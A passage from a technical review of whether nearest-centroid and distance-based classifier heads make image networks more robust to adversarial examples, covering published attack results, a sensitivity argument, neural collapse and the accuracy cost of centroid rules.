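The distance requirement was probably stricter than the confidence requirement. Gragnaniello and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the average distance between the features of a class and their centroid, so some genuine members of a class would fail to meet it. Ordinary images usually exceed a confidence of 0.9. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, measured an average confidence of 0.97 to 0.98 on clean images for two other CIFAR-10 networks. If ResNet32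 behaved similarly, attacks on the centroids had to produce a more typical member of the target class than attacks on the linear head did, which would make the centroid rule look more robust than it is.

A fairer comparison would use the same target class and the same limit on the image for both classifiers, and would count an attack as successful as soon as the label changed. It would also include untargeted attacks, since many attackers would accept any wrong label. Reaching the farthest class is the hardest task for an attacker, so the published success rates understate how often an attacker could cause some error with either classifier.

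### Face recognition

Gragnaniello and colleagues also attacked the face-recognition system from MCS2018, a contest they had entered, again trying to bring a picture close to another person's centroid. The system normally identifies people by turning each picture into a vector of 512 numbers with length 1 and comparing distances between vectors, so it has no linear head to replace.

The researchers tried two distance thresholds for success, 1.0 and 0.9. Vectors of unrelated people are nearly at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart, while vectors of the same person are 0.903 apart on average. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires a convincing match. The researchers note that 1.0 does not always identify a person reliably.

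They then repeated the test with a looser limit on image quality, replacing the minimum SSIM of 0.95 with a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. The new limit allows a typical change of about 8 levels per colour value.

| Attack | Threshold 1.0, SSIM limit | Threshold 0.9, SSIM limit | Threshold 0.9, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (white-box) | 84.62% | 62.76% | 98.98% |
| IFD | 81.74% | 56.86% | 99.16% |
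| IGE-QR-RG | 16.44% | 4.66% | 98.36% |
| NAttack | 64.08% | 35.20% | 90.90% |
| PQP | 95.80% | 83.52% | 99.60% |

Under the SSIM limit on visible change, the face system was harder to attack than the CIFAR-10 classifier. But the last column shows that this limit caused most of the failures. When the limit was removed, IGE-QR-RG went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding against the same system at the same threshold. The attacks could reach another person's centroid, but most could not do so without visibly damaging the picture.

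This limit would protect a system only if a person or program checked the pictures. It also makes the results hard to compare with tests that use an ℓ∞ budget. Any change within 8/255 would satisfy this looser, average limit, but an attack can also satisfy it while changing a few pixels by much more than 8 levels.

### Wang's plain distance heads

Wang reports a much larger difference between two versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10. One has a linear head and the other classifies by Euclidean distance, and neither had adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD, a very small ℓ∞ perturbation can make the linear version's accuracy collapse, while the distance version "maintains high accuracy". Wang shows this in a plot and attributes the difference to distances changing less than inner products when the features change.

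The result is surprising because ordinary training normally leaves a network with almost no robustness at 8/255, whatever its clusters look like. The attack's loss function could explain it. Wang does not say whether the plot comes from the DLR version of Auto-PGD or the cross-entropy version, which can stall when the scores are far apart. Training a distance head can create large gaps between scores, because moving the clusters further apart keeps lowering the training loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

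Pang and colleagues' preset centres also looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong centre in turn. Wang reports no comparable attack on the ResNet-34 with a distance head. Wang's result therefore shows only that the network is hard to fool with one attack, not that few adversarial examples exist.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the decision rule either. Wang describes both models as "trained normally", and modern distance classifiers usually train the feature extractor and the centroids together. If Wang did the same, the two models differ in their features as well as their decision rules.

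Wang's other two tests of a plain distance head used networks that already had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, replacing the linear head of a model by Cui and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but this test used only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD. Changing the head changes the scale and spread of the scores, which both affect how strong a cross-entropy attack is. A test with the DLR loss, or with a separate attack for each wrong class, could show whether the gain is real.

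On ImageNet, the distance head made the network less robust. Wang used a model by Xu and colleagues that ranked first on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, with a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 76.5%. The drop in clean accuracy does not fully explain the drop in robustness, because the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the attack also fell, from 74% with the linear head to 72% with the distance head.

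The ImageNet test was also more demanding. Wang's main protocol combines both versions of Auto-PGD with Square Attack and counts the worst result. It uses 40 steps instead of the usual 100, but applies the same settings to both heads. With a sample of 5,000 images, a three-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang attributes the loss to the large number of classes in ImageNet, which makes it harder for a plain distance rule to tell them apart. That is plausible, but the two experiments differ in the attacks as well as the data. The gain appeared under a single attack and the loss under several, so the stronger test may account for part of the change. Wang refers readers to the supplement for how the simplified ImageNet classifier was built, but it isn't explained there. Without knowing how Wang set the centroids or trained the head, other researchers would find either result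 difficult to reproduce.

### Attacks aimed at the original head

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) come closest to an independent check in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 until neural collapse set in, attacked the linear head with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and examined where the features moved.

The attack was designed only to raise the error on the true class, but the features jumped to another cluster and pointed almost directly towards the centroid of a wrong class. The centroids in these networks are equally far from their common centre, so the centroid closest in direction is usually also the nearest. The centroid rule would therefore usually make the same mistake as the linear head.

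This is strong evidence against the nearest-centroid rule as a defence for such networks, because the attacker did not need to know about the rule. An attack aimed at the centroids could only do better. The result also adds to the doubts about Wang's ResNet-34. If an attack on the linear head can move features all the way to a wrong centroid, a direct attack on a distance head should rarely fail, unless training with distances produces very different features or the attack has stalled.

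Su and colleagues found the opposite in the early layers. Centroids computed there classified about 40% of the same adversarial images correctly, while the network's own accuracy fell to around zero. The clean and attacked images formed equally tight clusters in these layers. The attack had hardly disturbed the early features, because small changes to them were enough to alter the final output.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, built a defence on this observation. They computed the centre of each class at several layers of an ordinary ResNet-18 and compared images with these centres by cosine similarity. If an image was not similar enough to any class across the layers, they treated it as adversarial and let three middle layers vote on the label. Otherwise, they kept the network's label. At 8/255, accuracy under Auto-PGD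 rose from 4.9% to 46.1%, close to the 50.74% they measured for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 92.24% to 80.01%.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness researchers have overlooked. Their attack was designed to raise the cross-entropy of the network's final output, not to move the middle-layer features across a boundary or keep the image similar to a class centre. An attacker who knew about the defence could do both, for example by combining the intermediate-layer attack of Yu and colleagues with a term for the similarity check. Sun and colleagues also used adversarial examples from the same attack to choose the threshold and the layers, so even the 46.1% may not carry over to other attacks.

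A similar problem affects tests of nearest-neighbour rules, which compare an image with individual training images instead of class averages. *THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training with two output heads, includes a test on an ImageNet network trained only on clean images. Under ten steps of PGD, the nearest-neighbour rule was 15% accurate and the softmax classifier 0.66%. But PGD needs a smooth loss, and choosing among stored images does not provide one, so the attacker has to build a substitute from the distances or attack another output of the network. The 15% is meaningful only if that substitute is a good one.

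### Changing the rule on robust features

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested whether robustness depends on the decision rule by changing the rule while keeping the features the same. In networks trained to resist attacks, it replaced the softmax classifier with a vote among the 50 nearest training images, comparing images by their features just before the final layer. The two classifiers had similar accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers and a reduced version of ImageNet. The paper concludes that the robustness comes from the features, "not the classifier itself". Su and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked training images gathered around the same centroids, and the centroid rule resisted the attacks along with the rest of the network.

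Centroids may still help when there are very few training examples. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) compared two ways of adding new classes to a frozen, adversarially trained feature extractor, using one or five images per class. They tested an ordinary linear head against a centroid rule that averages each new image's features with the centroids of the two most similar classes from the original training data. The centroid rule was more accurate in most settings under a 20-step PGD attack.

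The rule also improved clean accuracy, which suggests that the centroids were simply better estimates of the new classes. A linear head trained on one image per class can easily overfit to that image. With thousands of images per class, as in CIFAR-10, the centroids' advantage should mostly disappear. The rule also used information from other classes, which plain centroids do not.

Gains tend to be larger when researchers also retrain the extractor. Hess and colleagues trained their networks to move the features of each training image closer to the centroid of its class, then tried to fool the networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel. The attack's success rate fell from about 34% to between 5% and 7% for ResNet18, with almost no change in clean accuracy, and from around 50% to between 13% and 18% for VGG16. However, a one-pixel attack is weak, and it failed on about two-thirds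 of the images even against the ordinary ResNet18. And because the features changed along with the classification rule, the experiment cannot show that the centroids would have helped on their own.

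## Why might distances be less sensitive to perturbation, and does the argument hold?

Wang argues that distances resist attack because moving the features changes a distance by a smaller percentage than it changes an inner-product score. This is usually true, but the label depends on how far the features have to move before another class wins, and that distance is the same for a nearest-centroid rule and the equivalent linear head.

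### The sensitivity argument

Suppose an attack moves the feature vector from z to z + ε. A linear head without biases gives a class the score z·w, where w is the weight vector of the class. The score changes by ε·w, so its relative change is

S_c = |ε·w| / |z·w| = ‖ε‖ |cos γ| / (‖z‖ |cos θ_c|)

Here θ_c is the angle between z and w, and γ is the angle between ε and w. The length of w cancels. The relative change is large when z is nearly perpendicular to w, because the original score is then close to zero.

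A distance head compares z with a reference point μ. Moving z by ε changes its distance to μ by at most ‖ε‖, so the largest possible relative change is

S_d = ‖ε‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Wang asks when the inner-product score changes by at least as large a percentage as this worst case for the distance. If ε and z have the same lengths for both heads, the condition is

|cos θ_c| ≤ |cos γ| · ‖z − μ‖ / ‖z‖

The right-hand side still depends on the length of μ, but a simple bound removes it. Let θ_d be the angle between z and μ. However long μ is, z cannot be closer to it than to the line through the origin and μ, and the distance from z to that line is ‖z‖ |sin θ_d|. It is therefore sufficient that

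|cos θ_c| / |sin θ_d| ≤ |cos γ|

### Why the condition nearly always holds in high dimensions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. With the 2,048 features of a standard ResNet-50, that is about 0.02, and the cosine is between −0.1 and 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. In two dimensions, it falls in that range only about 6% of the time.

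For random z, the left side of the condition is close to zero, since cos θ_c is tiny and sin θ_d is close to 1. The right side depends on the attacker. Wang assumes that an attack pushes the features roughly along w, which makes |cos γ| close to 1, so the condition almost always holds.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If ε also had a random direction, cos γ would be as small as cos θ_c, and the condition would hold only about half the time. But the assumption is reasonable for an attack, because an attacker trying to change the label from y to j wants to move z along w_j − w_y. If the two weight vectors are equally long and at right angles, this direction makes an angle of 45° with w_j and 135° with w_y. In both cases |cos γ| is 0.71, far above 0.02.

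### The angles measured on ImageNet

Training moves real features towards the weight vector of their own class, so they are not random. Wang therefore measured the angles on ImageNet validation images, using one ResNet-50 with a linear head and another trained with a distance head. The table gives the average angles, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Head | Angle to own class | Angle to other classes |
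|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.8° (5.6°) | 90.0° (3.0°) |
| Distance | 74.3° (7.9°) | 101.3° (4.3°) |

At the average angles for an image's own class, the left side of the condition is 0.39/0.96, or 0.41. The condition then holds if the attack moves the features in a direction within about 66° of w or its opposite. It is even easier to satisfy for the other classes, which make up 999 of every 1,000 comparisons on ImageNet and so dominate the overall distribution.

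To see the size of the effect, suppose that z and all the reference points have length 10, and that an attack moves z by 1 directly along w. For the image's own class, with angles of 67° and 74°:

- The inner-product score changes by 1 / (10 × 0.391), or 26%.
- The distance is √(200 − 200 × 0.276) = 12.0, so it changes by at most 1/12.0, or 8%.

For a wrong class at 87° from z, one standard deviation from the average, the inner-product score changes by 191%. The distance to a wrong class at 101° is 15.4 and changes by at most 6.5%. Measured by percentage change, the linear head is about three times as sensitive as the distance for the correct class and nearly 30 times as sensitive for the wrong one.

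The measurements have two weaknesses as evidence about centroids. The derivation assumes that both heads share a feature extractor, but the angles come from two separately trained networks. The distance head's reference points also do not appear to be class means. In a standard ResNet-50, every feature is an average of non-negative numbers, so a class mean cannot be more than 90° from any feature vector. The average angle was 101°, which suggests that training produced reference points other than class means or that the network was not standard.

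### Why percentages do not decide the label

A classifier chooses the class with the best score, so its label depends on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score alters the percentage by which a perturbation changes each one, but doesn't affect the label.

In the earlier two-centroid example, the true centroid is at (0, 0), the rival's is at (4, 0), and z starts at (1, 1). Moving z by 1 to the right brings it to the boundary at (2, 1). The table shows how much this move changes the rival's score in three versions of the same classifier.

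| Score of the rival class | At (1, 1) | At (2, 1) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to its centroid | 3.16 | 2.24 | 29% |
| Equivalent linear score | −4 | 0 | 100% |
| Linear score with 100 added for every class | 96 | 100 | 4% |

Measured by percentage change, the linear score appears more than three times as sensitive as the distance. Adding 100 to every class's score makes it appear only one-seventh as sensitive as the distance. But all three versions give every feature vector the same label, and the attacker has to move z by the same amount to change that label. They are therefore equally robust, so a smaller percentage change does not make a classifier more robust.

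Wang's analysis has this problem even though it leaves out the biases. Adding one fixed vector to every weight vector still changes all the angles and percentages but, as shown earlier, does not change any of the labels.

The useful quantity is the feature-space margin. For a linear head, the shortest movement that changes the label from y to j has length

(s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

where s_y and s_j are the two scores. For a centroid rule, the same formula applies with the equivalent linear scores and with centroids in place of the weights. The average angles on ImageNet allow a rough comparison. If the reference vectors of each head are equally long and at right angles to one another, the margin between an image's own class and an average wrong class is 0.28 times the length of z for the linear head and 0.33 times for the distance head. The distance head's advantage shrinks from a factor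 of between 3 and 30 to about 18%.

Even that estimate makes the argument look stronger than it is. It uses the average wrong class, whereas an attacker can choose whichever class is easiest to reach, and it leaves out how far each network's features move when the pixels change. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only individual scores and leaves open the effect on the final prediction.

The argument also gives no clear prediction about robust accuracy, because insensitivity could explain either a gain or a loss. More classes mean more scores near zero, so the linear head should become more vulnerable as the number of classes grows. But on ImageNet, which has the most classes of the datasets tested, the plain distance head was less robust than the linear head, and Wang attributes this to the same insensitivity.

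### What could still make a distance head more robust

Although the two rules have the same form, a particular distance head can be harder to fool than a particular linear head. There are three possible reasons.

The boundaries may lie in different places, and either rule could leave the larger margin for a given image. However, there is a theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to produce a large margin. Soudry and colleagues proved that, if the features are fixed and a linear head can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns the head into a maximum-margin classifier (recounted in Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*). With two classes, the resulting boundary is as far as possible from the closest training example.

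Averaging can produce a worse boundary. Suppose there is one feature, class A has training examples at −3 and −1, and class B has two at 1. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0, so the closest examples are 1 away from it. The centroids are at −2 and 1, which puts the centroid boundary at −0.5, only 0.5 from the example at −1. The outlying example at −3 has pulled the boundary towards its own class. A centroid rule has no general advantage, but it could still have larger margins in practice, because the theorem describes where training eventually leads and real training stops earlier.

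Training with a distance head may also produce different features, because the loss gives the extractor different gradients. Any resulting gain in robustness would come from the extractor, and an ordinary linear head with the same boundaries would preserve it.

The attack may simply work less well on distances. Wang uses plain distances as scores, and their gradients can cancel even when a boundary is nearby. To test for this, a researcher can rewrite the trained distance head as its equivalent linear head, attack that version, and check whether the resulting images fool the original. Both versions give every image the same label, so if accuracy is lower under the second attack, the first attack was too weak.

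### Neural collapse

In many well-trained networks, even the difference between learned weights and class means largely disappears. Researchers often continue training after a network has labelled every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan and colleagues studied this late phase in three families of networks on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and trained 480 models in total. They found that neural collapse, mentioned earlier, consists of four changes:

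1. The features of the training images in each class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the average of all the features. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible. The angle is 96.4° for ten classes and 90.06° for 1,000.
3. The weight vectors of the linear head line up with the class means.
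4. The network's label approaches that of the nearest-centroid rule.

Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two changes imply the other two if the head is optimal for the collapsed features. Their proof covers a head that minimises squared error and the maximum-margin head described above. In both cases, the weights become proportional to the class means measured from the overall average μ_G. The network then chooses the class with the largest value of

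(μ_i − μ_G) · (z − μ_G)

Because the vectors μ_i − μ_G all have the same length, the centroid with the largest inner product is also the nearest. This holds for any feature vector z, so in a fully collapsed network, replacing the linear head with centroids cannot change the label of any image, clean or attacked.

Real networks only approach full neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured how often the linear head and the centroid rule disagreed on unattacked test images, and the rate fell towards zero as training continued. This does not show how often they disagree under attack in a partly collapsed network.

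### Did collapse make networks more robust?

Papyan and colleagues also claimed that collapse brings "better robustness". For each combination of network and dataset, they used the DeepFool attack on 100 test images to estimate the smallest change that altered the label. Between the point where training error reached zero and the end of training, this change grew by a median of about 2.5% of the length of the image vector and a mean of about 24.5%, so a few combinations must account for most of the mean increase.

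This evidence is modest because the researchers compared each network with an earlier version of itself, and other things besides collapse changed between the two. DeepFool can also miss smaller perturbations that would change the label, so an apparent improvement could mean the attack had become less effective.

The theoretical case concerns the last layer. Papyan and colleagues prove that when small random noise disturbs the features, the evenly spread arrangement makes errors disappear fastest as the noise shrinks. They also note that a head with this arrangement amplifies noise equally along every direction that separates the classes, so no such direction is especially fragile. Neither result limits how far the extractor moves the features when an attacker changes the pixels.

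*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the features of test images did not collapse in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and Su and colleagues found the same in their own networks. Even before it is perturbed, a new image is therefore usually further from its centroid than the training images are.

### What happens when an attacker targets a collapsed network

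Su and colleagues tested collapse under favourable conditions by attacking training images, whose clusters were as tight as the network could make them. They had trained two networks, a VGG and a ResNet18, for 400 epochs, well beyond zero training error. They compared the attacks described earlier with random noise whose standard deviation was also 8/255.

The random noise hardly disturbed the clusters, but after the attacks, the features of images from the same true class no longer formed tight clusters, and the class means were no longer evenly spread. This contrast fits the theory, which deals with noise that has no preferred direction.

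Grouping the same images by the network's wrong labels revealed the jumps towards wrong centroids described earlier, although the groups' average feature vectors varied in length.

Untargeted attacks sent many more images to some classes than to others, which made the geometry harder to measure. Su and colleagues therefore ran targeted attacks in a circle, from class 1 to class 2, class 2 to class 3 and so on. Every attack succeeded. The averages of the attacked features were again almost evenly spread in direction but had unequal lengths, and the individual features were more scattered than the clean ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

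The distances between class means show how much the extractor must have amplified the attack. In a collapsed network with ten classes, let R be the distance from each class mean to the overall average. Any two class means are then 1.49R apart, so a feature vector at its own centroid is 0.75R from the nearest boundary. No other arrangement of ten means at distance R from their average would put the closest pair further apart. Yet changing each pixel value by at most 3% of its range was enough to move the features across the boundary. Switching between clean training images of two different classes moves the features by 1.49R, only twice the distance to the boundary, and usually requires far larger pixel changes.

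These results do not necessarily contradict the DeepFool measurements. The smallest successful change may grow during late training and still remain well below 8/255.

Collapse is not sufficient for robustness, and it is not necessary either. Su and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training led to collapse, but TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, did not. TRADES also produces robust networks, yet by the researchers' measure their features were roughly ten times less collapsed than those from adversarial training.

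### Identical clean features, different robustness

The experiments leave open whether a better measurement of clean clusters could identify the robust networks. Alqithami's construction, introduced earlier, rules out any guarantee that one could, because its networks differ in robustness but share the same clean features, clean class scores and training loss.

The label depends on one feature, a, which depends only on the first pixel value, u. Without any spikes, the feature follows a straight line:

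a(u) = c(2 − 4u), with c ≈ 0.98

This gives c for the class 1 inputs, at u = 1/4, and −c for the class 2 inputs, at u = 3/4. The boundary is halfway between them, at u = 1/2.

Each spike is a narrow triangle, which a network can build from three ReLU units. These output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The spike for class 1 is zero at u = 1/4, falls to −2c at u = 1/4 + η, and returns to zero at u = 1/4 + 2η. The spike for class 2 has the same shape but points upwards. Both are zero at the clean inputs, so the clean scores stay at 0.98 and −0.98, and the cross-entropy at 0.13.

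With η = 0.01, raising the first pixel value of a class 1 input from 0.25 to 0.26 changes its feature from 0.98 to −1.02, so the input gets the wrong label. The next table shows how the distance to the boundary depends on the spike's width.

| Spike parameter η | Steepest slope of a | Margin of clean features | Pixel change that reaches the boundary (class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
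| 0.1 | 23.5 | 0.98 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | 1,960 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |

In each row, the pixel change is the margin divided by the slope. The slope acts as the Lipschitz constant for the feature that decides the label. Only the slope differs between the networks, and it cannot be determined from the clean features.

The result applies directly to the centroid rule. The two centroids lie at equal distances on either side of the boundary, so the nearest centroid always gives the same label as the networks' linear head. All of these networks have the same cluster tightness, separation, margins and confidence. Tight clusters of clean inputs therefore do not by themselves imply robustness under either rule.

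Clusters could still be a useful warning sign in trained networks if tightness and low sensitivity tend to occur together. To test this, Alqithami calls for experiments that measure the margins, how far the attack moves the features, and how often the attack succeeds, all in the same networks. Wang's comparison does not measure how far the features move, and assumes that the distance is the same under both heads.

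## How much ordinary accuracy does the centroid rule cost?

A network trained with the centroid rule from the start can lose almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, a network with one centroid per class labelled 77.31% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 77.52% for the same architecture with a linear head. Losses are larger when the centroids fit the features poorly or come from an earlier layer. One defence that relies on early layers lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about nine percentage points.

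### Why centroids can be less accurate than learned weights

A linear head can learn to ignore a feature that varies widely within each class. The centroid rule uses the class means as its weights, so it weights a feature by how far apart those means are, however noisy the feature is.

Suppose two classes have centroids at (0, 0) and (1, 2), and features are normally distributed around them with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first feature and 4 in the second. The centroid rule gives the second feature twice the weight of the first and mislabels about 38% of images. A linear head that used only the first feature would mislabel 0.6%.

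One remedy is to change the distance so that noisy features count for less. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, in *Large Scale Metric Learning for Distance-Based Image Classification*, treat the choice of distance as critical to the accuracy of distance-based classifiers. Another remedy is to train the extractor together with the centroid rule. In the example, the extractor could learn to shrink the second feature.

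When a defence adds centroids to a finished network, the accuracy it loses depends on the features that the original training produced. If the network is close to neural collapse, the centroid rule and the network's own classifier nearly always agree on clean images, so the loss should be close to zero. Few measurements exist for other finished networks. Gragnaniello and colleagues call their centroid classifier "somewhat inferior" but give no figure. The plain distance head that Wang tested on ImageNet lost two points of clean accuracy, but Wang used only ten training images per class for fine-tuning, so poorly placed reference points may explain part of that loss.

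### Deep Nearest Centroids

The 77.31% comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids*, who trained networks without any linear head. (Wenguan Wang, the lead author, is not the Kai Wang who proposed the sensitivity argument.) Their standard version gives each class four centroids, one for each cluster of similar training images. For each batch of images, training does the following:

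1. Score each class by its most similar centroid, and adjust the extractor to favour the correct class.
2. Divide the images of each class among its four clusters. On ImageNet, where a batch contains few images of any one class, this step also uses stored features from up to 1,000 earlier batches.
3. Move each centroid slightly towards the average of the features in its cluster, keeping 99.9% of its old value.

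They varied the number of centroids on ImageNet with ResNet-101, a 101-layer network:

| Final layer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear head | 77.52% |
| One centroid per class | 77.31% |
| Two | 77.54% |
| Three | 77.68% |
| Four | 77.80% |

With one centroid, the loss is 0.21 points, or about two images in every thousand. The linear head's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11 points over three training runs. Wang and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the single-centroid version, so the true loss could be zero or a few tenths of a point. With four centroids, the network was slightly more accurate than the linear version. The same was true of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (95.78% against 95.55%) and CIFAR-100 (79.91% against 79.81%), although differences this small could be due to chance.

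How the centroids are updated as the features change matters more than how many there are. When Wang and colleagues replaced each centroid with the latest average instead of moving it slightly, ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.80% to 73.82%. Using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of their own method lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A poor implementation can therefore reduce accuracy far more than the centroid rule itself does.

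Wang and colleagues show that a centroid classifier can be accurate on clean images, but they left adversarial attacks to future work, so their results do not show whether the accurate version is harder to fool.

### Normalised features and several centroids

Wang argues that Deep Nearest Centroids is accurate because of normalisation. The code rescales every feature vector and centroid to length 1 before comparing them, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity choose the same class. The network still follows a nearest-centroid rule, but the original lengths of the vectors no longer affect the label. This helps when length reflects something unrelated to the class, such as image contrast.

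Wang's main evidence is that reducing four centroids to one lowers accuracy by only 0.49 points. This is a good argument that the clusters do not explain why the network is about as accurate as one with a linear head, but it does not establish that normalisation is the cause. Neither Wang nor Wang and colleagues report training the same network without normalisation. In the few-shot experiments of Snell and colleagues, plain Euclidean distance was the more accurate choice, so normalisation does not always help.

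Using several centroids per class helps when a class contains distinct groups of images. Suppose there is one feature, and half the images of class A have the value −3, half have the value 3, and every image of class B has the value 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a single centroid per class cannot separate them. Two centroids for class A, at −3 and 3, do separate them. A deep extractor can often learn to bring such groups together, which may be why extra centroids added so little on ImageNet.

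The extra centroids seem to preserve differences within a class. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, using either Deep Nearest Centroids or a linear head. They then used each network's features to sort the test images into the 100 narrower classes by finding the nearest training image. Accuracy was 67.46% with Deep Nearest Centroids and 53.22% with the linear head.

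### The number and similarity of classes

Among networks with centroids at the final layer, the largest reported loss comes from an earlier method. Guerriero, Caputo and Mensink (2018), in *DeepNCM*, trained the extractor with one mean per class. Recomputing every mean after each update would be too slow, so they kept a running estimate and refreshed it every epoch, or pass through the training data. They report that DeepNCM performs "on par with SoftMax optimised networks". The comparison by Wang and colleagues, using ResNet-50, is much less favourable:

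| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 95.55% | 79.81% |
| DeepNCM | 93.67% | 72.75% |
| Deep Nearest Centroids, four per class | 95.78% | 79.91% |

DeepNCM's accuracy loss grows from 1.9 points with ten classes to 7.1 with 100. But CIFAR-100 also has more classes that resemble one another, and only 500 training images per class compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributes to the larger loss.

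Centroids can stay almost as far apart when there are more classes. If the network has enough features, ten centroids spread evenly at distance R from their average are 1.49R apart, 100 are 1.42R apart and 1,000 are 1.41R apart. Each image does have more wrong classes to be confused with, but that affects a linear head too. Similar classes are a problem more specific to centroids. Their means tend to be close together, so noisy features can easily outweigh the few that distinguish them, as in the two-centroid example above.

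CIFAR-100 allows a cleaner test because each picture has both a broad and a narrow label. With the 20 broad classes, ResNet-50 was 86.21% accurate with a linear head and 86.33% accurate with Deep Nearest Centroids. Both accuracies fell by 6.4 points with the 100 narrow classes, so having more classes that are also more alike hurt this version of the rule no more than it hurt the linear head.

Wang's alternative explanation for DeepNCM's decline, that Euclidean distances respond too weakly to small differences between classes, does not fit some of Wang's own results. Wang built a hybrid head that uses Euclidean distance but sets its reference points partly from a linear head's predictions. On three adversarially trained models tested on both datasets, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. Replacing the distance in this head with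 an inner product should have helped if weak sensitivity were the main problem, but on ImageNet it reduced clean accuracy from 78.0% to 73.1%.

Wang and colleagues instead blame poor estimates of the class means, which they say DeepNCM computes from one batch at a time. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 per class on CIFAR-10 but only one or two on CIFAR-100, so the estimates would be much noisier. This explanation fits the pattern, and Wang and colleagues' own method lost four points when its centroids followed the latest batch too closely. However, Guerriero and colleagues designed their running estimate to deal with this problem, and the unfavourable figures come from the developers of a competing method. The decline is a reason for caution about one way of training with centroids, and Deep Nearest Centroids is evidence that the loss can be avoided.

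### Centroids taken from earlier layers

Moving the centroids to an earlier layer lowers ordinary accuracy more, because a network separates the classes less well there. But Su and colleagues found that an attack on the final output changes the early features less.

Sun and colleagues tried to benefit from the early layers without paying their full cost on clean images. Besides the ResNet-18 described earlier, they tested a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, training it for 300 epochs so that tight clusters formed in several of its last layers. Without any defence, this network was 92.03% accurate on clean images and 4.91% accurate under attack. The defence labels an image in three steps:

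1. Measure the cosine similarity between the image's features and each class centre at several layers, leaving out the last few, and combine the results into one similarity per class.
2. If the highest similarity is at least 0.6855, keep the network's own label.
3. Otherwise, treat the image as adversarial. Layers 2, 3 and 4 each vote for the class with the most similar centre, and layer 4 decides if all three disagree.

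Clean accuracy fell by 9.3 points to 82.77%. The defence can change a label only when the check flags an image, so the check must have wrongly flagged at least 9.3% of the clean images. The loss would probably have been larger if early layers had labelled every image.

Under attack, accuracy rose to 44.17%. The check caught 80.28% of the attacked images. The network alone was only 4.91% accurate, so very few of the images that the check missed can have been labelled correctly. The vote must therefore have been right for roughly half of the images that the check caught. Depth again affected accuracy, which was 37.16% when only layers 2 and 3 voted and 43% when only layers 3 and 4 did.

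The attack, 20 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255, again targeted only the network's own output. Sun and colleagues report no attack on the similarity check or the vote for either network.

### How to compare clean and robust accuracy

Sun and colleagues compare their defence with adversarial training, which gave the same kind of network 77.64% clean accuracy and 52.94% robust accuracy. Their defence is therefore 5.1 points better on clean images and 8.8 points worse on attacked ones. Neither method is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how often attacks occur. If a is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, then

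overall accuracy = (1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × robust accuracy

The next table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Network | Clean | Robust | Overall, 10% attacked | Overall, 30% attacked | Overall, 50% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.0% | 4.9% | 83.3% | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Early-layer defence | 82.8% | 44.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial training | 77.6% | 52.9% | 75.2% | 70.2% | 65.3% |

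On these figures, the undefended network is best if fewer than 19% of inputs are attacked, the early-layer defence is best between 19% and 37%, and adversarial training is best above 37%. The formula weights all errors equally. If an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one, robust accuracy should have more weight, which favours adversarial training.

However, the comparison is fair only if each method faced an attack aimed at the rule it uses to choose labels. The attack targeted the network's output, which an adversarially trained network uses to choose the label. A stronger attack might lower its 52.94% somewhat. The early-layer defence ignores the network's output for every image it flags, so its 44.17% could fall much further under an adaptive attack.

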